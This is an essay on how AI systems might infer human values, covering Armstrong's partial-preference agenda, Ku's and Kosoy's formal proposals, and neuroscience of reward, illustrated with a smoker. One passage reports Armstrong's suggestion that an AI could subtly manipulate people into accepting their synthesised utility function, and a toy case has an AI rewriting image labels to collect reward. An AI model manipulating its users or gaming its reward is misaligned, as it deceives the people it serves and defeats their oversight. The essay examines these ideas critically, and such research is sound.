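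Armstrong gives a formal version in *Partial preferences and models*. A world is a list of values for N variables. A partial model splits the description of a world into a foreground, y, which the person is thinking about, and a background, z, which they are not. A partial preference is the judgement that one foreground, y⁺, is better than another, y⁻, whenever both have the same background. For the smoker, y⁺ is a cigarette after dinner and y⁻ is no cigarette.

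"For every z" is a strong condition because z can be any background, including a kitchen full of leaking gas. Armstrong replaced the definition with a preorder, a ranking that may leave some pairs uncompared, and admitted that this was a less intuitive picture of how people think. By the time of *Toy model piece 4 partial preferences re re visited*, he counted two failed attempts.

Each partial preference also has a weight for how strongly the person feels it compared with their other preferences. Because a mental model contains predictions as well as a verdict, a machine could separate the two. Armstrong imagines somebody who wants to date a particular person because they believe it would make them happy and respected. The machine should record the wishes to be happy and respected and, if the belief is false, steer them away from the date. The robot could treat the smoker's prediction of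 a miserable evening in the same way.

### How this escapes the proof, and at what price

Armstrong says that the proof he wrote with Mindermann does not apply to partial preferences, because it concerns only behaviour and mental models are part of the brain's internal process. For example, two people might always order tea, one because she pictures both drinks each time and likes the tea better, the other because he repeats his last order without picturing anything. They behave identically, but only the first makes the comparison that Armstrong counts as a preference.

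This conflicts with some versions of functionalism, the view that what matters about a mental state is the role it plays and not how the brain produces it. He also grants that his definition is a normative assumption, because he chooses to treat these comparisons as preferences and no fact about the brain requires this. He held the same position three years later in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, where he told the host, Daniel Filan, that what people say becomes evidence about their values only once someone assumes a connection between the two.

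So the proof holds, and Armstrong supplies one of the premises it shows are needed. The labelling problem also remains, because somebody still has to decide whether a given signal in the smoker's model marks the better picture or the worse one.

Armstrong's definition gives designers a way to explain why other methods go wrong. For example, people misstate their preferences when they have a reason to lie. A designer could give the machine a list of such cases, but it would eventually encounter one that was not on the list. Armstrong would also tell the machine what the cases have in common, which is that the person's words don't match their mental model. The machine might then recognize a new case by itself, such as a smoker who tells an insurer that they have quit.

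### Tying symbols to the world

To find "I wish I was rich" in a brain, a machine has to work out which activity stands for "I" and which for "rich". This is an example of the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols get their meaning. Armstrong treats it as a matter of prediction. To test whether a pattern of firing stands for rabbits, the machine checks whether the pattern predicts that a rabbit is nearby or that the person is about to mention one. If a pattern that supposedly stands for hunger occurs only during sex, the machine should drop the label "hunger" and try "sex".

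A brain has so many parts that someone could always cheat this method by picking an odd combination of them that happens to correlate with the presence of rabbits. Armstrong calls this overfitting and says researchers will need to be careful about which inner variables they allow.

Armstrong also relies on concepts coming in bundles, which he calls webs of connotations. Most people who want "natural" products associate natural with healthy, traditional and non-polluting. These qualities usually occur together, so the machine mainly needs to determine which of them a person wants when a product has some but not others. For the smoker, a cigarette provides nicotine, smoke, something to do with the hands and ten minutes away from the desk. A robot that offers a nicotine patch instead provides only the nicotine.

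Prediction seems to help much less with the part of the model that marks one picture as better. An observer can look for the rabbit, but nothing outside the head corresponds to "better" except what the person later does and says, which is behaviour again. Armstrong accepts that the people who do the grounding will inject some of their own judgements. He doesn't think this is particularly bad, because humans interpret one another in such similar ways.

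### Questions that nobody asks

Few of a person's preferences are in their mind at any one time. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong notes that while writing, he is thinking about how to get his idea across and not about politics, his safety or his taste in music, though he could immediately answer a question about any of them.

The machine needs those answers, but questions change people, and a machine rewarded according to the answers has an incentive to influence them. Armstrong's solution is the one-step hypothetical, a brief question that changes the person's state of mind only slightly. This allows "Imagine that you and your family are in space" but rules out a long description that could talk the person into something. He defines a person's basic preferences at a given time as the partial preferences that one-step hypotheticals would bring to mind.

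Most of the questions stay hypothetical. In the discussion of *One step hypotheticals*, a reader asked whether such questions reveal a hidden preference or force a choice that the person then sticks to for consistency. For example, someone might answer a question about the rights of a Neanderthal tribe at random and find reasons later. Armstrong replied that the later reasons hardly matter, because he doesn't intend anyone to carry out all these interventions. The machine would have to predict the person's answers from its model of them.

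Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, estimates that a machine could actually ask somebody only one or two questions about a violin before their attitude to it changed and tainted the rest of the data. A commenter asked whether the earlier answers might be the tainted ones, since people have thought about the subject for longer by the time they give the later ones. This question matters for the smoker, whose first answer may come from habit and whose tenth may come from reflection or fatigue. Armstrong's preference for short questions favours the first answer.

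Armstrong distinguishes simple preferences, which come from a single mental model, from composite preferences, which come from a chain of reasoning. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives the example of the fire at Notre-Dame in Paris, which threatened a relic said to be part of the True Cross. Ten firefighters could save it, with a 10% chance that all of them die. Few people have a single mental model that settles whether to send them, so the question sets off a chain of reasoning.

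Another commenter doubted that people always have a mental model of a choice. The commenter said they have no model of choosing between tea and coffee until someone asks, and the one they then invent depends on the wording of the question. Psychologists have tested how far questions create the preferences they seem to uncover. Armstrong replied that the person still has tastes, a general liking for pleasure and perhaps views on how to handle new choices, any of which might determine the preference. That works for tea, but it bases the preference on something more general, and harder to locate, than a model of the two drinks.

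### From comparisons to one scale

Once the machine has its partial preferences, it groups similar ones and extends each group to all possible worlds. The fear of one alley might become a dislike of pain, violence and theft anywhere. The machine groups a wish to see a film with a friend tonight with other wishes about films and friends. It also has to decide borderline cases, such as whether a friend in a very convincing virtual reality counts as company.

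It then has to put the groups on a common scale. Multiplying a utility function by any positive number does not change how it ranks outcomes, so a preference has no natural scale. Armstrong uses mean-max normalisation, in which the best possible outcome scores 1 and the average outcome scores 0. He told the Future of Life Institute that he had not found a method with all the formal properties he wanted, but that several seemed acceptable. The machine multiplies each score by the preference's weight and adds up the results. Adding tends to produce compromises, because few preferences are exact opposites. For example, somebody with both generous and murderous impulses might do charity work and play aggressive games online.

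Meta-preferences change the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the smoker's craving has a weight of 0.6 and their concern for health a weight of 0.5. The smoker also wants not to be ruled by cravings, and this meta-preference multiplies the craving's weight by 0.5 and the health weight by 1.4. The craving drops to 0.3 and health rises to 0.7, so health now counts for more.

Three possible futures illustrate what the robot would do. In the first, the smoker quits and has 30 healthy years left. In the second, the smoker keeps smoking and has 20. In the third, the smoker falls gravely ill now and has no healthy years and no cigarettes. Only the second future satisfies the craving.

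| Future | Craving score (mean-max) | Health score (mean-max) | Total with original weights | Total after the meta-preference | Same weights, worst = 0 and best = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quits | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Keeps smoking | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Falls ill | −0.50 | −1.25 | −0.93 | −1.03 | 0.00 |

Smoking scores higher than quitting with the original weights, but lower after the meta-preference changes them. The last column keeps the new weights but uses another common normalisation, in which the worst outcome scores 0 and the best scores 1, and smoking scores higher again. The health scale now extends down to grave illness, so ten lost years lower the score by a third of a point instead of three quarters. The gap in craving shrinks by a smaller proportion, from 1.5 to 1.

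Mean-max is sensitive to which futures are on the list, because they affect the average. If the machine listed two grave illnesses instead of one, quitting and smoking would tie at 0.60, even though nothing about the smoker had changed.

Armstrong expects small changes in the method to alter what an AI does, but not to turn a good result into a disaster. His example is a person torn between judging a population by its total welfare and by its average welfare. An AI that weighted the two at 45 to 55 would build a very different world from one that weighted them at 55 to 45, but a person who is about evenly split should find both worlds roughly equally acceptable. The table is consistent with this, since illness comes last every time. The answer to the smoker's question about cigarettes, however, depends on the scale. Armstrong suggests that the AI could take the scale from trade-offs that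 people imagine for themselves. A smoker who has honestly weighed ten years of health against cigarettes would supply such a trade-off, though many smokers have probably avoided doing so.

### Identity, idealisation and disaster

By default, Armstrong treats preferences about oneself differently from preferences about the world. Wanting to understand black holes oneself, for example, is different from wanting somebody to understand them. He thinks these identity preferences are more fragile, and suggests combining them with a smoothed version of the minimum, so that the result depends mostly on the least satisfied preference. Suppose the smoker wants to be honest and to be good company. Adding the scores would favor a future that scores 1.0 for honesty and 0.1 for company over one that scores 0.5 for each. Taking the minimum would favor the second future, which preserves more of the smoker's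 sociable side.

A strong meta-preference can override these defaults, but a weak one need not override a strong ordinary preference, such as love for a particular person. Armstrong is wary of giving meta-preferences too much weight. He imagines wanting to be more compassionate and becoming someone who wants to be more compassionate still. Eventually he values insects as much as humans, then rocks as much as humans, and finally gets rid of humans because they damage mountains.

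For this reason, Armstrong does not aim at reflective equilibrium, in which a person revises their preferences until these no longer conflict with their meta-preferences. Someone who wanted nothing would be in perfect equilibrium. He prefers a messier result that stays close to the person's original preferences. The drawback is that the method corrects false beliefs but not bad values, so a cruel person's utility function would include their cruelty.

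The final step is to check for disaster. The sum already provides some protection, since nearly everyone has a strong preference against killing everyone, which counts against any such outcome. The designers can also add a few tests and give somebody the power to veto the result. Armstrong acknowledges that this looks circular, because if the function faithfully combines everything a person wants, it is hard to see by what standard it could be a disaster. He answers that some worries, such as the fear of a world that looks wonderful but is secretly terrible, don't fit the form of a partial preference.

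The proposal produces a utility function for one person. In *Combining individual preference utility functions*, Armstrong considers adding up different people's functions and notes that many preferences are about how others behave or what they experience. He left this problem out of the agenda so that it would not distract from the rest.

### Further assumptions in the procedure

The procedure's normative assumptions include the choice of time window as well as the claim that comparisons in mental models count as preferences. The smoker's weights before the first cigarette of the day differ from those half an hour later. A short window captures momentary urges, while a long one allows preferences to drift or be manipulated. Armstrong starts from the present because, he says, enough pressure could turn him into a Nazi, whose preferences he would not now endorse.

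Armstrong discusses the same difficulty in *Models of preferences in distant situations*. If the machine consults the person as they would be in a distant situation, the machine may have influenced who they became. If it applies their present preferences instead, they may later object bitterly to what their past self wanted.

Armstrong also gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations, even when the person holding them feels certain. He imagines a race of people bred to want slavery very strongly without enjoying it. Our objections to slavery mostly assume that slaves are forced and that people tend to enjoy what they want, and neither is true of this race. He would rather avoid futures where moral categories break down like this, because he thinks they are more likely to hold a great loss than a great gain. The caution is reasonable, but it also discounts the views of people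 whose deepest convictions concern extreme cases, such as pacifists who would not kill even to stop a massacre.

The levels of meta-preference also need an order. Each level may refer only to those below it, which prevents circular references. For example, "All simple meta-preferences should count for less" is itself simple, so it would reduce its own weight. Armstrong leaves preferences like this unresolved. Even with ordinary meta-preferences, it is unclear who should assign the levels, since "I don't want my principles to run my life" could be a wish about principles or another principle.

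Armstrong's end product is a utility function, although he agrees that human preferences are nothing like one. He chooses it mainly because it is stable. Someone who would swap chocolate mousse for cherry pie, cherry pie for maple pie, and maple pie for mousse may go through the whole cycle once before noticing, and the dessert they end up with depends on the order of the offers. Preferences that are not utility functions tend to drift because of such accidents, and he would rather settle them deliberately.

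Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a utility function cannot represent values that have no common measure, and they dispute that people or machines ought to maximise expected utility. Armstrong maintains that a utility function can express almost any pattern of preference. For example, a morality of strict rules becomes a function that gives 1 for keeping all the rules and 0 for breaking any. Being able to write down such numbers doesn't show that every comparison has a right one. Armstrong accepts this, and told AXRP that the value of the *Mona Lisa* in human lives is undefined for anyone who hasn't sat down to work it out. He argues that most of the answers people might give would still lead to a world with both art and people.

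### Objections and replies

Armstrong first wrote that standard machine learning should already be able to turn partial preferences into full ones. A commenter disagreed, saying that they valued "positive conscious experiences" but could not tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one, which seemed a very hard philosophical problem. The commenter added that people extend such concepts by philosophising, so researchers might first need to understand what that involves and teach it to a machine. Armstrong replied that the problem falls under symbol grounding and agreed that machine learning could not yet solve it.

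Moving the problem doesn't make it much easier. Armstrong's method of grounding tests a symbol by predicting something an observer can check, such as whether a rabbit is present. Nobody can independently check whether a strange system is having a pleasant experience, so the machine would have nothing to test its prediction against.

In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019), Steiner likes the outline better than most but thinks it has too many hand-designed parts. Researchers in image recognition spent years designing features for computers to look for, but the approach that finally worked used much larger models with almost no such features. The computer scientist Rich Sutton called this pattern the bitter lesson.

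When his interviewer at the Future of Life Institute raised the lesson, Armstrong answered that it applies where researchers can compare results with what they want, as when they check whether an image classifier has correctly identified a cat. Nobody has the correct utility function to compare with, he argued, so more data cannot reveal that the method has oversimplified a person. He adds constraints by hand to rule out disasters. He is right that researchers have no correct utility function for comparison, but this also makes the constraints hard to check.

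More specifically, Steiner argues that a machine that learns only to predict people will tend to describe them at a finer level than the one at which their values make sense. Someone who wants to be healthy, for example, might happily become a cyborg, while someone who wants to keep their particular organs would refuse. A commenter replied that all of machine learning needs better generalisation anyway, and that a machine could look for cases where its candidate interpretations disagree and ask about those. Steiner doubted that people could reliably tell an AI what they value, even with prompting. Language models have since learned to use words like "healthy" much as people do, which eases the worry about everyday cases, although Steiner was mainly concerned about unfamiliar ones.

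Steiner also trusts the scheme less with each layer of meta-preference, because people often describe how to reason about their values in ways that would be disastrous if a machine followed them. The smoker's meta-preference happened to favour health, but an anorexic's wish to be stronger than their hunger has the same form and would harm them.

One commenter challenged Armstrong's argument that even a crude version of the method would avoid the worst outcomes. In one example, an AI notices that human contact is sometimes painful and ends it. Armstrong wrote that people plainly don't want total loneliness, and that a very intelligent AI would see this too. The commenter objected that if the synthesis procedure is separate from the AI and hands it a finished utility function, the AI's intelligence cannot improve the procedure. Armstrong clarified that the procedure defines an ideal, which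 the AI uses its intelligence to approximate.

This answers the objection, but it depends on designers getting the AI to pursue the definition and on the definition capturing what people care about. The commenter then asked about both conditions, and Armstrong pointed to the rest of the agenda and said both needed more research.

Another reader argued that a person is a cluster of atoms and has preferences only under some way of modelling them. Once designers have chosen the model and the procedure, no "actual preferences" remain for the AI to check its answer against. Many people would find this unsettling, but Armstrong accepted it and replied that it was one of the reasons he wrote of synthesising a utility function rather than learning one. He suggested telling people that they have no consistent preferences, and that the AI will look for a good approximation that covers the contradictions.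 If so, nobody can measure how far the approximation is off, and the test for disasters has to catch most of the mistakes.

People may also not accept the utility function that the method builds for them. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that this was one of the two conceptual problems that worried him most. (The other was how people could keep improving morally rather than just drifting.) He expects people to reject any account of their preferences that a machine gives them, largely because it came from a machine. The method cannot include this reluctance as one more preference, because the reluctance is directed at whatever the method produces. Armstrong compares this problem to the self-referring statements in Kurt Gödel's work on logic.

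Armstrong suggests involving people in constructing the utility function so that they feel some ownership of it. He also suggests that, if the designers were confident the function was safe, they might want the AI to subtly manipulate people into accepting it. A commenter asked why people shouldn't change the function when they disagreed with it, and pointed out that anyone who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less. The commenter seems right. A smoker who says "no, that isn't what I want" may be showing the reluctance Armstrong describes or may have found a mistake, and an AI that persuades them to accept the function loses the chance to find out which.

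### From the agenda to concept extrapolation

Armstrong called the agenda version 0.9 and hoped to revise it after criticism. By 2022 he was at a company called Aligned AI, working on a problem the agenda had left open. He had described human values as contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and thought only the last was really hard to deal with. In his slides for a talk, *"Generalised" models*, he gives the example of a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. Such a person had strong preferences about their country, but those preferences did not determine what to want after Yugoslavia broke up.

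Armstrong calls this model splintering, which happens when the concepts behind a goal no longer coincide. Concept extrapolation is the attempt to extend the goal to such cases. In one of his toy cases, an AI earns reward for pictures labelled happy. In its training data, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face has "sad". The AI then gains the ability to change the writing, so it can put "happy" on an unsmiling face. The company published a benchmark in which a system has to detect this kind of divergence and propose several interpretations of its reward.

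Even simple pictures allow many readings. In another test, a picture of one handwritten zero above another has the label "zero". People see two features, the upper digit and the lower one, but a computer could learn the label from the left-hand curve of either. Additional unlabelled pictures help show which features matter. If the computer sees many zeros above ones, it learns that the upper and lower digits can differ. Armstrong told AXRP that this insight came from running the experiments, not from the theory.

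Filan asked Armstrong how an AI would dismiss absurd readings of a person's preferences. Suppose someone has always wanted a high bank balance. Their past behaviour also fits a wish for a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain, a record that keeps getting longer, reaches a certain length, and for a low balance after that. Armstrong suggested averaging over the strange readings so that they cancel out. Filan replied that averaging a value with its exact opposite leaves a person who wants nothing. Armstrong then argued that the ordinary reading is simpler, though he did not want to rely too heavily on simplicity, and that other human values do not suddenly reverse.

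He also returned to the 2019 agenda. Hardly anyone, if asked, would want their values to flip because a blockchain had grown, and that meta-preference can count against the absurd reading. But he now described building up from people's basic values as only one of several ways to extrapolate, along with starting from meta-preferences or relying heavily on human feedback. He said nobody yet knew which would work best.

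Armstrong thinks the harder task is getting the right interpretation onto the list of candidates at all. Once an AI is unsure whether the goal is videos of happy people or people who are actually happy, he considers most of the problem solved, because the AI can ask or find a course of action that suits both. Neither approach works for the smoker. "Wants to smoke" and "wants to quit" are on the list from the start, but the smoker gives both answers when asked, and no shopping list suits both.

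## Proposals to compute values from a complete model of the brain

Armstrong's agenda starts from comparisons that people could notice in their own thinking. The AI alignment theorists June Ku and Vanessa Kosoy instead assume that a machine has an excellent model of the physical world, including the people in it, and each tries to write a definition that picks a person's values out of that model. Nobody has applied either definition to a real brain. The assumption is still useful, because if a machine had every fact about a brain and still couldn't determine what the person wanted, better scanners would not help.

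### Finding a decision algorithm in a brain

Ku published MetaEthical.AI in 2019 as computer code with philosophical comments. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku's introduction to the code, assumes unlimited computing power and a complete low-level causal model of the world and the adult brains in it. The model specifies which brain state follows from which, and what would follow if someone changed part of a state, but it does not label anything as a belief or a desire.

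The machine first has to find the beliefs and desires. It searches through decision algorithms, which are abstract descriptions of an agent with degrees of belief, preferences and a way of choosing. For each one, it looks for a translation from brain states to states of the algorithm. When the smoker sees a kiosk, for example, the machine can run the brain model until the smoker acts, then translate the result into a decision. It can also translate the starting brain state into something like "believes the kiosk is open and wants a cigarette", then use the algorithm to compute the decision. Both methods must give the same decision for every possible input, including those the smoker will never encounter.

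More than one algorithm may pass this test, so Ku adds further criteria, listed in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*. The best algorithm greatly compresses the description of how the brain works and explains as much of the brain as possible. Its probabilities are coherent, and it is instrumentally rational, meaning that it takes the steps that serve its preferences.

Charity is philosophers' term for interpreting others as rational where possible. Ku's method uses charity as the normative assumption that separates preferences from mistakes. For example, charity counts against Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-greedy pair, in which a person always picks the worst option, because such a person is not instrumentally rational.

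Charity is a reasonable assumption about most people, but the criteria can conflict. An algorithm that makes the smoker perfectly rational might need a long list of special tastes, such as a taste for cigarettes on the third day of an attempt to quit. A shorter algorithm might describe that cigarette as a lapse. Somebody has to decide how to trade off brevity against rationality, and that decision determines which of the smoker's actions count as mistakes.

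The machine also has to identify what the preferences are about. A commenter on Ku's 2021 talk, *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart*, gave the example of a thermostat in which a metal spring opens and closes a switch. Nobody can tell whether it works to warm or cool the room without knowing whether the switch is connected to a heater or an air conditioner. The commenter argued that human desires likewise depend on what the brain is connected to. Ku replied that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states, and that people refer to outside things by reasoning about causes. On this account, the smoker's idea of a cigarette is roughly "whatever causes this taste and smell", and the machine can find that idea in the way the brain reasons.

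The commenter then asked for whom the machine's account of the brain is supposed to be the better explanation. An observer who could track every particle would predict the smoker perfectly without mentioning wants. Ku holds that physical states really are beliefs and desires if they play the right role, but Ku chose the criteria for that role to match how people interpret one another.

### Idealising the person by their own standards

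Ku wants the machine to serve an improved version of the smoker's preferences, namely the utility function that the smoker's decision algorithm would arrive at if it made better decisions and avoided "unrelated distortions of value". Which decisions count as better depends on the person's meta-preferences (Ku calls them higher-order preferences), such as the smoker's wish not to be ruled by cravings.

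Ku first tried to extract these standards from the brain and apply them directly, but later concluded that the brain is too messy for this. In Ku's current proposal, the machine simulates all the ways the person might continue and combines the utility functions of these future selves. It weights each continuation by how well it satisfies the person's higher-order standards, how far it is still the same agent, and how likely it is.

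Suppose, with invented numbers, that the smoker has three possible continuations and that the machine multiplies the three factors:

| Continuation | Meets own standards | Same agent | Likelihood | Weight | Weight without likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks it over and stops wanting to smoke | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Carries on as now | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Loses the craving after a head injury | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

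The smoker who never reconsiders gets the most weight, mainly because people usually carry on as they are. If the weighting leaves out likelihood, the smoker who reconsiders gets twice as much weight as the one who never does. What the robot buys could therefore depend on whether the weighting includes likelihood, which no brain scan could settle.

A larger value judgement is that a person's standards for choosing values have authority over the rest of what they want. Ku describes the work as neutral about what those standards are, but suspects that they amount to some form of reflective equilibrium, which Armstrong declined to aim for. One reader of the summary objected that "one person's bias may be another person's taste", and that distortions are much of what makes people unique. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that does not come from satisfying the person's higher-order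 standards, and that those standards can differ between people. This definition is clear but has odd results. If the smoker fell in love next year and wanted to quit for the other person's sake, the change would be a distortion unless one of the smoker's existing standards supported it.

Another commenter suggested that people's moral views come largely from the status games they play, and that many people want to protect those views from reflection. Ku said that the method avoids such biases by following only correct reasoning from a person's own standards. Ku considers this an advantage over a 2012 proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, which simulates the whole person, including their biases. Ku's reply works if the wish to avoid reflection is a bias, but for some people it may be one of their deepest standards, which the method would then have to follow.

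The last step combines everyone's idealised utility functions into one. A reader noticed that the result ranked outcomes but did not measure how much better one was than another, so the machine could not choose between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed and planned to rank gambles as well.

Ku hopes to have turned the philosophical problem into an engineering problem, but much of the engineering remains. About 42% of the procedures had an automated test when Ku introduced the code. The only step Ku knew to be strictly uncomputable was measuring Kolmogorov complexity, which could be approximated. The other steps would take an absurdly long time on any real computer. The brain model is also missing. Ku suggests that a whole brain emulation, a working simulation of someone's brain, could be used instead, but none exists for a human.

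### Kosoy's score for what an agent wants

Kosoy's proposal relies less on brain scanning and more on mathematics. She introduced it in 2022 as PreDCA, short for precursor detection, classification and assistance, and has since renamed it twice. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she describes the aim as superimitation, pursuing another agent's goals significantly better than that agent does. The machine must identify the right agent and then infer its goals.

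It does this with a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which a machine's goals depend on which computations the universe runs. To test whether a program is running, the machine considers whether the world would look different if the program's output were different. If the smoker's decision process had produced "walk past", the packet would still be on the kiosk's shelf, so the process is running somewhere.

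A precursor is an agent that could have prevented the machine from existing by acting differently. The person who switched it on is a precursor, and so is anyone who could have cut the power. To identify the user, Kosoy suggests starting the machine in a room with one person, who reads its screen while it watches them through a camera. No other agent would have such a short loop of cause and effect with the machine in its early history. Designers would have to make sure nobody else was in the room, or the machine might serve the wrong agent.

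Kosoy also needs a way to tell agents from other programs and to infer what they want. In a simple version of her measure, which takes the agent's beliefs as given, a candidate utility function U gets the score

K(π′) − K(U).

Here π′ is the shortest policy that does at least as well by U as the agent's own policy, and K is Kolmogorov complexity, measured in bits. A goal scores highly if it is short to state but pursuing it as well as the agent does requires a long policy.

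Consider a strong chess player, again with invented numbers:

| Candidate goal | Bits to state the goal | Bits in the shortest policy that does as well | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 2,000 | 50,000 | 48,000 |
| Lose | 2,010 | 100 | −1,910 |
| Make exactly the moves this player makes | 60,000 | 60,000 | 0 |

A program that resigns at once is at least as good at losing as the player is, so "lose" gets a very low score. The score therefore distinguishes wanting to win from wanting to lose, which a simplicity prior could not do. The third goal resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy reward function. It describes the player perfectly but has no advantage over the policy itself, because stating it takes just as many bits.

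Their theorem still holds, because Kosoy has added a normative assumption, that people are good at getting what they want. This assumption works for chess but gives a troubling answer about the smoker. Finding an open shop at eleven at night takes some skill, and a very short program would do it worse. But a program that does nothing would smoke less than the smoker, who is bad at quitting. Based on outward behaviour alone, "wants to smoke" would therefore score higher than "wants to quit".

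Kosoy suspects that a later version of the measure would treat some of a person's inner mental life as a kind of input and output, so that it scored thoughts as well as outward actions. An hour spent resisting a cigarette would then be evidence about the smoker's goals. Nobody has worked out whether this evidence would be enough to change the result.

Readers also pointed out that a short program that searched every possible line of play could play superb chess if it had unlimited time, so even a grandmaster might get a low score on Kosoy's measure. Kosoy agreed that the measure is a toy model and that a realistic one must account for computing time. She had also conjectured that an ideal agent's policy would determine its utility function almost uniquely, but this is false as she first stated it, because the utility of situations that the agent never enters can change without affecting which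 policy is best. A machine much more capable than its user could easily bring about such situations, and it would then need the part of the utility function that the user's policy does not determine.

### The user's past and the user's coherence

Kosoy would infer the user's goals only from the user as they were before the machine began to influence them. As in the assistance game, the machine then has no incentive to change the user. But choosing the cut-off date is a value judgement, like choosing Armstrong's time window. If the smoker switched the machine on during a bad week, it would serve the values they held that week.

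*A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* raises a broader form of this concern, that the method may not separate a user's considered values from their biases and the quirks of their civilisation. The critic expects these biases and quirks to have a permanent effect, even though the user may well want to leave moral questions to future generations, in which case the machine would too.

The critic also doubts the test for whether a program is running. Suppose one program looks for a proof that a mathematical system is consistent, another looks for a proof that it is inconsistent, and only the first is running. If one succeeds, the other must fail, so changing the output of the second would still change the world. The test therefore finds programs that the universe holds information about, which may include some that nobody is running. This is a serious flaw in a machine that is supposed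 to locate a particular person.

People often object to Kosoy's proposal that humans are not coherent enough to have utility functions. She answers that anyone who calls an AI "aligned" or "safe" already assumes that people have fairly well-defined values. She compares these values to the sun's centre of mass, which is useful in astronomy even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. The comparison is fair for much of what people want, but a small change in what we count as the smoker's "real" self can reverse the answer about cigarettes, whereas moving the sun's boundary by a few kilometres hardly moves its centre. Kosoy accepts that the theory may have to cover people who contain several agents or whose preferences vary over time, but she would start with the simplest case.

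### The brain's built-in teacher

A 2024 roadmap for using neuroscience to make AI safer includes inferring the brain's loss functions among its seven proposals. A loss function measures how badly a learning system is doing, which the system uses to improve. Researchers could train artificial neural networks on a candidate task and check whether the networks' activity comes to resemble a brain's. They could also apply inverse reinforcement learning to animals, or compare related species that behave differently. They would need recordings of many neurons during natural behaviour, but the roadmap describes neuroscience as fundamentally short of data. It reports that recording capacity doubles every 5.2 years for electrodes and every 1.6 years for imaging.

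Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, has a theory of where in the brain to look for values, which the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone describes in the magazine Asterisk. In his theory, Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, starts with little useful knowledge and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed at birth and supplies the signals that train the learning subsystem. These signals reward things such as food, warmth, play and company.

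The steering subsystem has no built-in information about what a person will learn. Marblestone gives the example that he would feel ashamed if he made a mistake in front of a scientist he admires, even though no innate circuit contains the concept "scientist". Byrnes proposes that the brain has circuits called Thought Assessors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them, that each learn to predict one reaction of the steering subsystem from whatever the person is thinking. One might predict goosebumps and another crying, while a third predicts how rewarding a thought is overall. These predictions would let innate reactions attach to ideas the person has learned.

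Some evidence, mostly from animals, supports the theory. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found that a disproportionate number of its cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which fits the idea that evolution put most of its detailed instructions there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send different signals to different compartments of a learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song of an older tutor. Marblestone thinks that many details of the theory are still unproven, and that testing them properly would take large brain-mapping projects and several years.

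In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne propose that the US government spend $150 million over five years on complete wiring diagrams of five small-mammal brains. The brains would come from a male mouse, a female mouse, a prairie vole (which forms lasting pairs), a tree shrew (which is territorial) and a naked mole-rat (which lives in highly cooperative colonies). Comparing them could reveal which circuits go with which social instincts. New microscopes and software might cut the cost of mapping one brain from about $1 billion to about $30 million.

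Much of the necessary data doesn't yet exist. Researchers have a full wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain, but in mammals they have mapped only pieces of cortex of about a cubic millimetre, and a mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres. Those pieces also leave out the deep structures that produce reward. When Marblestone and Payne made their proposal in 2025, nobody had mapped the full reward circuitry of any mammal. Their schedule allowed two years for the first complete mouse brain, and a human brain is far larger. A wiring diagram also wouldn't show what a signal is for, so the labelling problem would remain.

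### Honesty at the cost of comfort

Even a complete map of a person's reward circuits would not be a map of their values, because people can value doing things that feel bad. For example, suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong dose, but the patient comes to no harm and nobody else notices. The nurse reports the mistake anyway, dreads the meeting with the manager and sleeps badly for a week, but would still report it if it happened again.

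On Byrnes's theory, the nurse probably has no innate circuit for honesty, but may have circuits that respond to approval, fear and other people's distress. As a child, the nurse may have admitted to something and been treated kindly, or lied and felt sick. Thought Assessors would have learned to predict those reactions, until the thought of hiding a mistake became unpleasant even when nobody could find out.

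Suppose a machine had a perfect map of the nurse's steering subsystem and tried to maximise that subsystem's reward signals. It could keep the nurse from noticing any more mistakes, or arrange for warm praise no matter what the nurse did. Either plan would make the nurse more comfortable, but the nurse would reject both. The reward signals helped to produce the nurse's honesty, but the nurse now wants the patient and the hospital to know the truth.

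Someone with the same innate circuits could have grown up in a family that punished every confession, and might value discretion instead. To tell these two apart, the machine would need to know what each had learned. Reward signals can also depend on the occasion. When a young songbird practises alone, its brain corrects its errors sharply, but when it sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. So the signal depends on both the quality of the song and what the bird should be learning at that moment.

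A defender of the neuroscience route could reply that reward and honesty do not conflict here, because the thought of being a liar may be so unpleasant that reporting the mistake is more rewarding overall. That may be true, but the value would then lie in the learned prediction of reward rather than in the innate signal. The same kind of prediction makes a packet of cigarettes attractive to a smoker. Later experiments have measured such value signals in human brains, but somebody would still have to decide which of them express values and which only cravings.

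The nurse might also give a different kind of reason, such as that hiding the mistake would be cowardly. "Cowardly" both describes an act and condemns it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences fail to capture the rich meaning of values like these. A machine given only a number for how unpleasant the nurse finds concealment could not infer which other acts the nurse would call cowardly.

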